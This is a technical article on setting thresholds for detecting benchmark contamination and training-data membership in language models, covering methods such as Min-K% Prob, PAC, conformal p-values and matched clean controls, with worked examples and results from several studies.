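The AIME controls probably understate the false positive rate on MATH-500, and the same limitation applies to thresholds for Min-K% Prob. For Olmo 3, the looser test flagged 8.0% of MATH-500 and 3.3% of AIME with 60% of each problem shown. The difference of almost 5 percentage points probably overstates how much of MATH-500 leaked, because only 1.6% of its problems had specific flags and Olmo 3's flags did not track how often the problems appeared in the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 2. However, the test flagged only two of the 60 AIME problems, which is too few to measure precisely how the false positive rates differ.

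The test can also miss leaks. Anand reports that Wu and colleagues found earlier that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly after seeing 60% of each one. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fine-tuned version of that model, completed only 2.6% exactly. Fine-tuning may have removed the model's ability to reproduce the exact wording while leaving some of the benefit of training on the problems.

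### Questions, answers and answer options

An auditor can score a question alone, with its correct answer or with a full set of answer options. Each choice changes which tokens enter the average. In the invented example at the start, the model that had not trained on the ethanol question gave it a score of −3.71, based on "boiling" and "ethanol". Suppose the auditor adds ten highly predictable tokens after the question, such as option letters and punctuation. The text now has 20 tokens, so the score uses the lowest four:

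$$\frac{-3.91-3.51-3.22-2.30}{4}\approx-3.24$$

The score rises by almost 0.5 although the question and the model are the same. Rare names or numbers in the answer options could lower it instead. A threshold set on questions without options is therefore unreliable for a multiple-choice benchmark, even if the questions are similar.

Scoring only the answer causes a larger problem. If the answer is one of four letters, a model that assigns them equal probability gives each a log-probability of −1.39. This is far above the average scores quoted earlier for whole texts, so a threshold set on prose would flag the answer to almost any multiple-choice question.

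*PaCoST* tested both choices on a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. The cutoff was the average probability of 0.1 described earlier. The table shows the share of correct verdicts. For the original model, the correct verdict is always "clean" because WMDP was released after the model.

| Text scored | Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Other questions |
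|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Fine-tuned | 2% | 97% |
| Question and answer | Original | 94% | 98% |
| Answer only | Fine-tuned | 86% | 60% |
| Answer only | Original | 100% | 100% |

When the score covered both the question and the answer, the test flagged 2% of the leaked questions and 3% of the clean ones, so it couldn't distinguish them. With the same threshold, scoring only the answer flagged 86% of the leaked questions but also 40% of the clean ones.

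The original model's FPR on answers was zero because it tended to write long responses that included improbable tokens. After fine-tuning, it gave a single option, often with a probability close to 1 even when the option was wrong. The answer-only score therefore reflected whether the model answered correctly. An auditor who set a threshold on a model's long responses and applied it to one-letter answers could easily mistake a change in format, or better knowledge of the subject, for contamination.

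### Chat templates, formulas and code

Models trained as assistants usually receive questions inside a chat template, which adds markers for the start and end of each turn and sometimes an instruction before the question. Including these tokens can change the score in the same way as adding predictable answer options. Even if the auditor leaves them out of the average, text before the question gives the model more context for predicting the question's first words. Anand, and separately Banaei and colleagues, avoided these effects by giving assistant models raw text. It is safest to treat the reference and the benchmark identically.

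The same content can also score differently depending on the format of its formulas. Banaei and colleagues compared papers in LaTeX, a markup language used to write formulas, with similar papers in text extracted from PDF files. A model trained on neither set could distinguish them with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers put both sets into the same format, the AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF text, close to chance.

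If the scores in both formats are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUC of 0.84 means their averages are 1.4 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 5% FPR on the lower-scoring format would flag 41% of clean texts in the higher-scoring one. Code benchmarks may have a similar problem, since they can present a programming task as a description, an unfinished function or a full solution with tests. An auditor would need clean examples in the same layout as the benchmark to measure the effect.

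A difference in format can also hide a real leak. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a paper's LaTeX source raised the likelihood of its PDF text only about a third as much as it raised the likelihood of the source (95% interval 10% to 53%). If a maths problem leaked in LaTeX, an auditor who scores a plain-text copy may miss most of the evidence, even with a threshold calibrated on clean plain-text problems.

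## How measured thresholds vary by text domain and model

Real datasets usually differ in date, topic, length and format all at once. Bowen Chen, Namgi Han and Yusuke Miyao studied the combined effect in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (released in 2024, presented at ACL 2025). They calculated the best threshold for thousands of combinations of text and model, and found that it varied between domains, within a single domain and with model size.

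### The experiments by Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They used texts from the Pile's training portion as members and held-out texts as non-members. They sampled these texts by cutting them to a given length, by choosing texts whose full length fell in a given range, or by dividing each domain's texts into ten groups by length. The Pile had enough texts for 27 combinations of domain and sampling method. Testing each combination with ten length ranges, six models and three random samples took 4,860 experiments per detection method. The 2025 version adds 900 experiments on OLMo models.

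Each experiment used four fifths of its texts to find the threshold with the highest geometric mean, the rule described earlier. Only the 2024 version prints the formula. Both versions cite a 1950 paper by William Youden, which proposed a different measure, TPR − FPR. If the scores of members and non-members are normally distributed with equal spread, both measures peak halfway between the two averages, so the choice of measure should matter little.

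The resulting box plots show thresholds that differ between domains, with outliers even within one domain. According to the appendix, the threshold for Min-K% Prob also drifts gradually in one direction as models get larger, but the appendix doesn't list Min-K%++ among the scores that do this. A score that subtracts a reference model's loss had fairly stable thresholds across model sizes but completely different ones across domains.

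On the Pythia models, AUC was more strongly linked to text length for Min-K%++ than for Min-K% Prob. On OLMo, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.20. AUC also tended to fall when members and non-members shared more seven-token sequences. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods partly detect differences in wording instead of membership.

### The best threshold for a weak detector

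Most of these experiments gave AUCs close to 0.5, or chance, similar to Wang and colleagues' results on matched data. Among the Pythia runs with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58, the average was 0.516 for Min-K% Prob and 0.520 for Min-K%++. Only 127 of the 4,860 runs for Min-K% Prob exceeded 0.55, compared with 410 for Min-K%++.

This affects what the thresholds mean. If a detector can't distinguish members from non-members, a threshold that flags a share $p$ of one group also flags a share $p$ of the other. The geometric mean is then

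$$\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is highest when $p$ is one half. The rule therefore picks roughly the median score and flags about half of the clean texts. When the threshold moves from one domain to another, it is mostly following the typical score of each domain. This is good evidence of distribution shift, but it doesn't show that any of the thresholds would be useful in an audit.

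The geometric mean is also nearly flat around its peak, at 0.50 when $p$ is 50% and 0.49 when $p$ is 40%, so sampling error can easily move the threshold. The smallest sets in the study had 100 members and 100 non-members, with 80 of each used to choose the threshold. A rough calculation for a set of that size and a detector at chance gives the threshold a standard error of about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. The FPR at the chosen threshold could then range from about 30% to 70%. Some of the variation within domains is therefore probably noise, and some probably comes from text length.

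Chen and colleagues warn that detection may get worse when a threshold is used for another domain or model size. They did not apply thresholds from one domain to another, so they report no false positive rates after transfer.

### Accuracy and false positives after transfer

Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested transferred thresholds in *WildTrace*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model five times over on 10,000 examples. They chose the threshold that most accurately separated 50 members from 50 non-members in one kind of task, then applied it to programming tasks. The table shows the average accuracy over ten repetitions. In the first row, the threshold also came from programming tasks.

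| Threshold set on | Min-K% Prob | Min-K%++ | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 68.8% | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| Instruction following | 66.5% | 73.9% | 68.7% |
| Question answering | 65.9% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| Maths | 51.5% | 67.9% | 58.7% |

For Min-K% Prob, two of the three transfers reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points, but the maths threshold reduced it almost to chance. Min-K%++ did better with the maths threshold but lost almost ten points with the question-answering threshold, and those results also varied widely between repetitions. Chen and colleagues had suggested standardising scores to make thresholds more stable. Min-K%++ already standardises scores at each token, and these results suggest that doing so prevents some failures but not others.

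The maths threshold probably failed because maths text is more predictable. *WildTrace* tested a perplexity-based score on examples the model had not trained on, and the score separated maths from programming with an AUC of 0.88 and maths from question answering with an AUC of 0.95. A threshold high enough for maths would therefore miss most of the programming tasks that a model had trained on.

Transferring a threshold in the opposite direction would wrongly flag clean examples. If the clean scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.88 means that maths scores average 1.7 standard deviations higher than programming scores. A threshold with a 5% FPR on programming would then flag about half of the clean maths examples. One set the same way on question answering would flag about three quarters of them.

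The fine-tuning in this test was also unusually easy to detect. When Zhang, Liu and Wei fine-tuned the model in two passes over 2.15 million examples, which is closer to normal practice, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.569 on programming. Under the same assumptions about the scores, even the best possible threshold would classify only about 55% of examples correctly.

They also tried fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the target's own scores, which needs no reference dataset. This gave Min-K% Prob an accuracy of 68.2%, almost as high as with a threshold from other programming tasks. But half of the target texts were members. On a clean benchmark, the same method could still split the items into two groups and label the higher-scoring group as leaked.

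A transferred threshold can flag more clean texts than intended, which accuracy alone doesn't show. *TIDEmark* (2026) measured this in watermark detection, a related field that looks for a statistical pattern deliberately added to generated text. It set cutoffs for a 5% false positive rate on clean text from one dataset and applied them to three others. The rate rose most on LCC, a set of code-completion tasks, where it reached 9.0% to 10.1%. Calibrating on several datasets together can also hide a high error rate on one of them. A cutoff calibrated on all four datasets had a false positive rate of 4.9% overall but 9.0% on LCC.

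These errors are smaller than the 24% that Duan and colleagues measured when they transferred a Min-K% Prob threshold from newer to older Wikipedia articles. A watermark score measures an artificial pattern, so it should depend less on how predictable the text is than Min-K% Prob does.

Some thresholds seem to transfer between datasets. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested a membership score on a small Qwen 3 model with two datasets. The best cutoff was 0.6 on clinical notes, with an accuracy of 80.8%, and 0.5 on Wikipedia, with 83.8%. Using 0.6 on Wikipedia would have lowered the accuracy only to 83.6%. With a detector this strong, a threshold can be slightly wrong without misclassifying many texts. However, the result covers only one model and two datasets, and the same error would misclassify many more texts with the weak scores common in contamination audits.

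### Thresholds from subsets of one dataset

*Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (Ye, Hu et al., 2024) appears to offer stronger evidence for stable thresholds. Its PAC score compares the gap between a text's most and least likely tokens with the same gap in shuffled copies of the text. To test the threshold, Ye, Hu and colleagues drew random subsets containing 10% to 50% of a dataset and chose the best threshold for each. The table gives the standard deviation of these thresholds and the accuracy.

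| Dataset | Min-K% Prob: accuracy | Min-K% Prob: threshold SD | PAC: accuracy | PAC: threshold SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 58% | 0.58 | 65% | 0.14 |
| StackMIAsub | 55% | 0.25 | 58% | 0.09 |
| Both combined | 55% | 0.26 | 58% | 0.07 |

PAC's thresholds varied by only about 0.1, which Ye and colleagues take to mean that a small sample is enough to set a robust threshold. This variation is hard to compare across methods because their scores have different scales. The compression-based score had even smaller standard deviations, between 0.01 and 0.03, but its accuracy was only 52% to 57%. StackMIAsub also has five times as many texts as WikiMIA, which probably explains part of the difference between their results.

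A random subset has the same mix of dates, topics, lengths and formats as the rest of its dataset, so the spread of thresholds across random subsets reflects sampling error but not distribution shift. The same is true of a confidence interval computed from the reference dataset. If a second dataset's scores were all 1 higher, its thresholds would be equally stable but also 1 higher.

The combined dataset doesn't solve this problem, because StackMIAsub supplies about five sixths of the texts and Ye and colleagues report a single accuracy for the mixture. A threshold could perform well on StackMIAsub and badly on WikiMIA without changing that figure much. A transfer test would set the threshold on one dataset and measure the error rates on the other.

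### Why scores are not comparable between models

A threshold calibrated on one model can also fail on another. Larger models usually predict text better, even text they haven't trained on, so their scores on uncontaminated text tend to be higher.

Suppose an auditor sets a threshold of −6.355 using a small model whose clean scores average −8, with a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier example, this gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 12.6%. The auditor then applies this threshold to two larger models whose clean scores have the same standard deviation but higher averages. Only the small model has trained on any of the benchmark.

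| Model | Average clean score | Share leaked | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −8.0 | 10% | 5.8% |
| Medium | −7.6 | 0% | 10.7% |
| Large | −7.2 | 0% | 19.9% |

The large model looks more than three times as contaminated as the small one, although only the small one saw any test items. Scoring only the answers, as the adapted test in *PaCoST* does, can have a similar effect, because a more capable model answers more items correctly and so the test tends to flag it more often.

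Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, also affect the score. Take the earlier question about ethanol and the model that had not trained on it. Suppose another model's tokenizer splits two of the words:

| Word | As one token | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | 0.02 | "boil": 0.025 | "ing": 0.80 |
| ethanol | 0.03 | "eth": 0.04 | "anol": 0.75 |

The second model assigns each whole word, and therefore the whole question, the same probability as the first model does. But it splits the question into 12 tokens, and the two least likely have log-probabilities of −3.69 and −3.22. The question's Min-K% score rises from −3.71 to −3.45 only because the tokenization changed.

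*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence that such differences matter. It trained a classifier to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, using the probabilities and other features of individual tokens. Training on 18,000 examples worked much better when they were split evenly across 30 combinations of model and dataset than when they all came from one. The paper's explanation is that variety prevents the classifier from relying on quirks of one model, such as its tokenizer or the scale of its logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities.

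Later training can also change the scores. Training a model as an assistant may raise the probability it assigns to text in the style of its answers and lower the probability it assigns to ordinary web pages. The share of a benchmark's questions flagged as contaminated could then change even if the later training included none of them.

Ye and colleagues used PAC to estimate how much of GSM8K and two other datasets four OpenAI models had seen. PAC flagged 95.3% of GSM8K questions for davinci-002, 84.6% for the smaller babbage-002, 82.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64.0% for GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure comes from only 50 questions. They report these rates as contamination without giving the threshold or saying whether it was the same for all four models. The older base models may have seen more of GSM8K, but differences in score scale between models could produce the same ranking.

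The figure for davinci-002 is also hard to reconcile with PAC's accuracy. PAC's 65% accuracy on WikiMIA, a balanced set, means that its TPR there is 30 percentage points above its FPR. With the same gap, a flag rate of 95.3% would require an FPR of at least 65%, because the flag rate can't exceed the TPR. So if PAC was no more accurate on GSM8K than on WikiMIA, its threshold would have flagged at least 65% of the questions even if none had leaked.

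An auditor can remove much of the difference between models by scoring the reference dataset separately with each one, as Sun and colleagues did. But this works only if the gap between reference and target is about the same as it would be with no leaks, and that gap also depends on the model. In their results, LiveBench's average score was 3.6 higher than WikiMIA's for gemma-7b but 1.0 lower for Yi-1.5-6B. A correction for the difference between two datasets can therefore suit one model but have the wrong sign for another.

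### Separate thresholds for each model and benchmark

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, recommend choosing a separate threshold for each combination of model and benchmark. They had access to the training data of seven Llama 1 and Pythia models, so they could measure overlap directly instead of using probabilities. Their most successful score is the length of the longest run of at least eight tokens that a benchmark item shares with the training data, divided by the length of the item.

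Their method, ConTAM, looks for the threshold at which removing the flagged items lowers the model's benchmark score most clearly. It maximises

$$z=\frac{S_{\text{all}}-S_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $S_{\text{all}}$ is the model's score on the whole benchmark, $S_{\text{clean}}$ is its score on the $N$ items that pass as clean, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results for individual items on the whole benchmark. Singh and colleagues found that separate thresholds were crucial for avoiding false positives, especially in maths problems, where a phrase such as "a mosaic with chips of" can overlap with the training data without helping the model. By a false positive they mean an overlap that gives no advantage, which is different from a flagged item that the model never saw.

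The table shows the best thresholds for three Llama 1 models using the longest-match score.

| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters | 33 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| MMLU | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| HumanEval | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| MATH | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the largest model, the best threshold for MATH is more than four times the one for BIG-Bench Hard. Differences between model sizes are small except on TriviaQA, so these results support benchmark-specific thresholds more strongly than model-specific ones. But an item's overlap score depends only on the text and the training data, so it is the same for all the Llama 1 models. Any variation between models in the table must therefore come from noise or from differences in how much the models benefit from overlap. With Min-K%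 Prob, the scores also change from model to model, which makes a shared threshold harder to justify.

An auditor without the training data could apply the same formula to items flagged by Min-K% Prob, but the formula would not reliably find a good threshold. Deleting flagged questions can lower a model's score even if nothing leaked, so the formula might select a threshold that separates easy questions from hard ones.

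## Calibrating on clean items from the audited benchmark

An auditor can avoid transferring a threshold from another dataset by setting it on matched clean controls, which are items that the model has not trained on and that resemble the benchmark's questions in source, date, length and format. Ideally, the benchmark's makers plan for these controls before release. For example, they could write 1,200 questions, publish 1,000 chosen at random and keep the other 200 private. The private questions' scores then indicate how the published ones would score if none had leaked.

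With controls in hand, an audit has six steps:

1. Group controls that are near-copies or share a passage, and count each group as one item.
2. Train a classifier to tell the controls from the benchmark using only their text. Continue only if it does no better than chance.
3. Score both sets with the same model, prompt format and value of k.
4. Divide both sets into bands by length in tokens.
5. In each band, use some of the controls to set a threshold at the chosen false positive rate (FPR).
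6. Apply the thresholds to the remaining controls and to the benchmark, and report both flag rates.

The text-only check in step 2 is easy to pass with too little data. With 100 test items in each group, a classifier that guesses at random will usually have an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58, so an AUC of 0.54 is weak evidence of a match. Shihab and colleagues at first accepted two groups if the 95% interval for the AUC included 0.5 or the AUC was at most 0.55. They later required the interval's upper limit to be at most 0.55. Even perfectly matched groups need roughly 250 test items each to pass the later rule with any regularity.

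A simple classifier can also miss differences that affect a language model's scores. A model released before the benchmark, the controls and their source texts existed provides another check. It can't have trained on either set, so a clear gap between its scores on the two sets indicates a mismatch.

The flag rate on held-out controls in step 6 can reveal a mistake in setting the threshold, but not a poor match between the controls and the benchmark. If every control scores 1 lower than it should, as in the earlier example, the threshold will still flag about 5% of the held-out controls, but it will flag 26% of the benchmark's clean questions. Comparing flag rates across controls of different dates or topics therefore helps. If the rate varies a lot among them, it probably differs on the benchmark too.

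### The conformal p-value

Instead of a simple yes or no, an auditor can give each question a conformal p-value, which depends on its rank among $n$ controls:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{n+1}$$

With 99 controls, the denominator is 100. If four controls score at least as high as the question, its p-value is 0.05. If none do, it is 0.01, the lowest possible value. Flagging every question with a p-value of 0.05 or less is the same as using the fifth-highest control score as the threshold.

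The p-value is valid if a clean question is exchangeable with the controls, meaning that shuffling the 100 items would not change the joint distribution of their scores. A clean question is then equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth, so its chance of being in the top five is 5%, or less if some scores tie. This is true even if the scores aren't normally distributed or the detector is poor at identifying contamination.

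Without exchangeability, this argument fails. The formula corrects for the small number of controls, but not for a shift.

Even with exchangeable items, the 5% is an average over the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the true FPR varies from set to set. If the scores are independent and continuous, and the threshold is the $K$th-highest of $n$ control scores, the FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters $K$ and $n-K+1$. The table applies this result to a target of 5%.

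| Controls | Threshold | Lowest possible p-value | True FPR for 95% of control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 0.05 | 0.1% to 18% |
| 99 | 5th-highest score | 0.01 | 1.7% to 10% |
| 999 | 50th-highest score | 0.001 | 3.7% to 6.4% |

Setting a separate threshold for each narrow length band reduces the mismatch in length but increases this uncertainty, because each threshold is based on fewer controls. An auditor who divides 99 controls into four bands has only about 25 in each.

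Matched controls also allow a more cautious estimate of how much leaked. If a share $a$ of the benchmark leaked, the earlier formula for the flag rate gives

$$\text{flag rate}-\text{FPR}=a\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\le a$$

Apart from sampling error, the difference is a lower bound on the leaked share, and the auditor can calculate it without any known members. In the running example, where 10% of the benchmark is leaked, the bound is only 5.8% − 5% = 0.8%. For a clean benchmark, the difference averages zero.

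### Calibrated tests of memorization

Cooper and colleagues used this approach to test whether a model had memorised particular passages. They scored each passage by the probability that the model, given the preceding 50 tokens, would reproduce it exactly. They tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, dated 2021 to 2023, and used 5,000 passages from 2024 entries as controls.

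For the 32-billion-parameter model, a false positive rate of 0.1% required a probability cutoff of 0.95 for 10-token passages but only 0.0000089 for 50-token passages. A capable model can often predict 10 tokens of a text it has never seen, so only a probability near 1 is evidence of memorization. It almost never assigns even a very small probability to the exact wording of 50 unseen tokens, so the cutoff for these passages can be much lower. A single cutoff for both lengths would either flag many clean short passages or miss most memorized long ones.

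The 50-token sequences provided more evidence of memorization than the 10-token ones, even though the model reproduced them less often. When it chose its most likely token at each step, the model reproduced 7.5% of the 10-token members and 0.7% of the 50-token members. But it also reproduced about 1.8% of the 10-token controls, so ordinary predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length. Using the cutoffs for a 0.1% FPR and subtracting that rate, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 1.06% of the 10-token members and 2.64% of the 50-token members.

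Controls can keep a badly designed test from misleading an auditor. When Cooper and colleagues asked an assistant version of the model to repeat a passage, it correctly copied 70.1% of members and 70.6% of non-members. An auditor who tested only the members might have mistaken this copying for extensive memorization.

Twelve of the 5,000 controls from 2024 (0.24%) were not clean because they contained text from before the training cutoff. Ten of these were among the highest-scoring controls. At the strictest possible level, where the threshold is the highest control score, removing the twelve raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

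The damage would be much smaller at an FPR of 5%, because the cutoff would be the 250th-highest control score, and removing ten higher scores would move it only to about the 260th-highest original score. At either FPR, the highest-scoring controls are worth inspecting first. Cooper and colleagues removed only texts whose earlier source they had confirmed. An auditor who discarded controls just for scoring high would lower the threshold and create false positives.

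The test misses memorization if the controls have leaked, and it flags clean text if they score too low. The second problem may affect this experiment too, because the controls are newer than the members. Duan and colleagues found that a difference in date between Wikipedia articles can greatly increase the FPR of Min-K% Prob. An exact match of 50 tokens is probably less sensitive to date, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining shift could raise the true FPR above the stated level.

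### Controlling the share of false accusations

An FPR of 5% means that 5% of clean questions are flagged, but the share of flagged questions that are clean can be much higher. In the running example with 100 of 1,000 questions leaked, 45 of the roughly 58 flagged questions are clean, or 78%.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, control this share directly. Their method, PTDI, calculates a conformal p-value for each of the $m$ items under test and sorts the values from lowest to highest. It then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once. The procedure finds the largest $k$ for which

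$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

and flags the $k$ items with the lowest p-values. Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$th-lowest p-value and $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable share of clean items among those flagged, on average.

PTDI also adjusts for the number of members in the test set. Clean items have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members rarely have values near 1, so the density of p-values near 1 indicates the share of clean items. Multiplying every p-value by this share lets PTDI flag more items without exceeding the target.

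On WikiMIA with a small Pythia model, the target was for at most 5% of flagged items to be clean. The actual share was 4.9% for PTDI and 13.1% for an earlier method. With Min-K% Prob on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the adjustment raised the share of members found from 52% to 86%, but the target there was 50%. If half of the test items are members, flagging all of them would also meet that target.

WikiMIA is also a favourable setting for the method. The guarantee requires the calibration texts and the clean test texts to come from the same distribution, and randomly splitting WikiMIA's newer pages easily achieves this. The members are older pages, so their dates probably explain some of the method's success in finding them. The guarantee would not hold for a benchmark of old questions if the threshold were calibrated on those newer pages.

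The procedure also needs many controls. With 99 controls, no p-value can be below 0.01. For 1,000 questions and a 5% target, $k\alpha/m$ reaches 0.01 only when $k$ is 200, so without the adjustment the method flags either at least 200 questions or none. With 999 controls, that minimum falls to 20.

Adding more controls can't fix a very weak detector. In the running example, about two-thirds of the questions that score more than three standard deviations above the clean average are still clean. A method that limits false accusations to 5% of the questions it flags would therefore almost always flag nothing, and that result would provide little evidence about whether the benchmark leaked.

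An evaluator comparing several models needs a single set of questions that is clean for all of them. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, extend the approach to this problem with a method called JECS. It reverses the test by calibrating on texts known to be in a model's training data, so a low p-value means that a question is less familiar to the model than almost all of those texts. JECS then takes each question's highest p-value across the models, so a question can pass only if it looks unfamiliar to every model.

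Selecting questions separately for each model and then combining the selections does not keep contamination below the target. In a simulation with four models and a target of at most 10% contaminated questions, keeping every question that passed for any model gave a set that was 76% contaminated. Keeping only those that passed for all four still gave 37%, because this rule also discards clean questions. JECS gave 3.8%.

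Taking the highest p-value is so cautious that it also rejects many clean questions. JECS corrects for this by using questions with high p-values to estimate how contaminated ones are distributed. In a test with 16 versions of LLaMA-7B, Min-K% Prob and a 10% target, the correction raised the share of clean texts kept from 5.5% to 71.5%. About 100 known members were enough for calibration. But Liu, Zeng and Wei had fine-tuned the models on the members, so the members were probably easier to recognise than questions that leaked during pre-training.

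Known members must also match the leaked questions. Liu, Zeng and Wei suggest taking them from sources such as benchmarks' public training questions, which developers often include in training data on purpose. A model may have seen those questions many times. A test question that leaked only once would then score lower than the calibration items and could pass as clean.

### Comparing whole sets

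Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a set of texts as a whole, without judging each text separately. LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect set with a set known to be clean. It uses part of each set to learn weights for its membership scores, which include perplexity and a version of Min-K% Prob, then applies a t-test to the remaining texts.

The test detects small mismatches between the sets as well as leaks, so it needs exchangeable controls at least as much as a threshold does.

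Zarzecki and colleagues tested LLM Dataset Inference and two alternatives on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct, or 60%. Adding up their results by method gives these totals, with uncertain verdicts counted as incorrect:

| Method | What it compares | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect set and real unseen texts | 105 of 144 |
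| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect set and machine-written texts | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without another example from the same dataset | 71 of 144 |

CoDeC needs no clean controls. It assumes that an extra example helps a model less if the model was already trained on the dataset. But it gave similar scores to the training and test portions of a dataset, so the scores could not be used to identify which portion the model was trained on.

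On OLMo 2, LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of GSM8K, which the model had trained on, but also those of MMLU and DROP, which it had not (the false positives described earlier). It did not flag the test questions of any of the three benchmarks. A positive result therefore did not depend on whether the model had seen the questions. The method was right in 12 of these 18 cases, while always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15.

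The method also missed real training exposure to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in all seven medical models tested. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend it only when the auditor has an unseen comparison set drawn from the same distribution.

### Random splits of one corpus

Shihab and colleagues report more favourable evidence for calibration within a single corpus. In their first experiments, the members and non-members came from different corpora, and a text-only classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.95. They then split each corpus at random into two halves of 700 texts and trained small models further on one half. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54. In a later round, nine of 12 combinations of model and corpus met the stricter limit of 0.55.

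A detector's strength, $e$, is measured here as the gap between the average member and clean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. In the running example, $e$ is 0.5. In the experiments that passed the text check, the values of $e$ on one part of the data and on a held-out part differed by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.35.

It would be convenient if an auditor could use $e$ to decide how many questions to test. For a comparison of averages with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting that a share $a$ of the benchmark leaked, the standard approximation is

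$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.49}{a\,e}\right)^2$$

With $a$ at 10% and $e$ at 0.5, the auditor would need about 2,500 questions, which is more than many benchmarks contain.

The formula failed in all nine combinations that passed the text check. At the sample sizes it recommended, the chance of detecting the leak was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. Because $e$ had changed little between splits, Shihab and colleagues suspect the formula's normal approximation, though they did not isolate the cause. The approximation is unreliable for small samples, and the formula had recommended only 8 to 42 items in three earlier trials.

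Simulating the planned test with the calibration scores worked better than using the formula. In eight of the nine combinations, the simulation gave sample sizes that had a 79% to 92% chance of detecting the leak. In the ninth, it found no adequate size, whereas the formula recommended 22 items, and a test of that size would have detected the leak 1% of the time.

These results suggest that calibration carries over between random halves of the same corpus, where exchangeability holds by design. They don't test transfer between benchmarks. They also concern the difference between averages, so they don't directly measure the FPR of a threshold for single questions.

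The leaks in these experiments were also easy to detect. In one case the members scored more than four standard deviations above the clean texts, compared with half a standard deviation in the running example. The models were small and several years old, and Shihab and colleagues have not yet tried their method on newer models or on the cases that Zarzecki and colleagues collected. It is not yet known whether the same stability holds for the faint traces left by ordinary pre-training.

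Two sets from the same benchmark can also differ by chance. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a model on only the answers to 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. These questions then scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than 200 others. But a model trained without the answers showed the same gap, so the leak had no measurable effect. A chance gap of this size isn't surprising, because the standard error of the difference between two sets of 200 questions is 0.1 standard deviations.

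### When matched controls are unavailable

Most existing benchmarks have no private questions that their makers set aside at random. For some material, no one can create new controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of most models and whose author is dead. They suggest using a broader set as controls, such as other mystery stories that the model has not seen, and stating that the result depends on this choice.

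An auditor without a closely matched control set could calculate thresholds from several plausible sets and use the highest. Cooper and colleagues did something similar with books. They set cutoffs by pairing older books with recent ones by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and also tried applying the strictest cutoff to every book. Using the highest threshold reduces the risk of false accusations but misses more leaks, and it still wrongly flags clean benchmark questions if they score higher than all the control sets.

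Another option is to write new controls, but imitations introduce their own distribution shift. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a model on part of the suspect dataset and has it write new endings for the remaining texts. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave it 2,000 documents, roughly the size of a benchmark, a text-only classifier could tell the real endings from the generated ones with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. On Hacker News posts, the method missed the training posts and flagged the unseen ones for all four models.

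When the writing models were trained on nearly all of each dataset, the text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. So the approach can work with enough text, but a benchmark of a few thousand short questions doesn't contain enough.

Reworded versions of the benchmark's own questions are also not reliably clean, because if a question leaked, the score of its reworded version may rise too. In a test by Shihab and colleagues, training on exact SQuAD questions raised those questions' scores by 1.01 standard deviations, and training on paraphrases still raised the original questions' scores by 0.70. Using reworded questions as controls could therefore set the threshold too high.

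Developers of closed models often withhold the token probabilities that an auditor needs to calculate Min-K% Prob. The auditor can still run a completion test on matched controls, but can't choose the FPR if the test records only whether the model reproduced the text. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the FPR was about 1.8% for 10 tokens and 0.04% for 50, and changing the length was the only way to change it.

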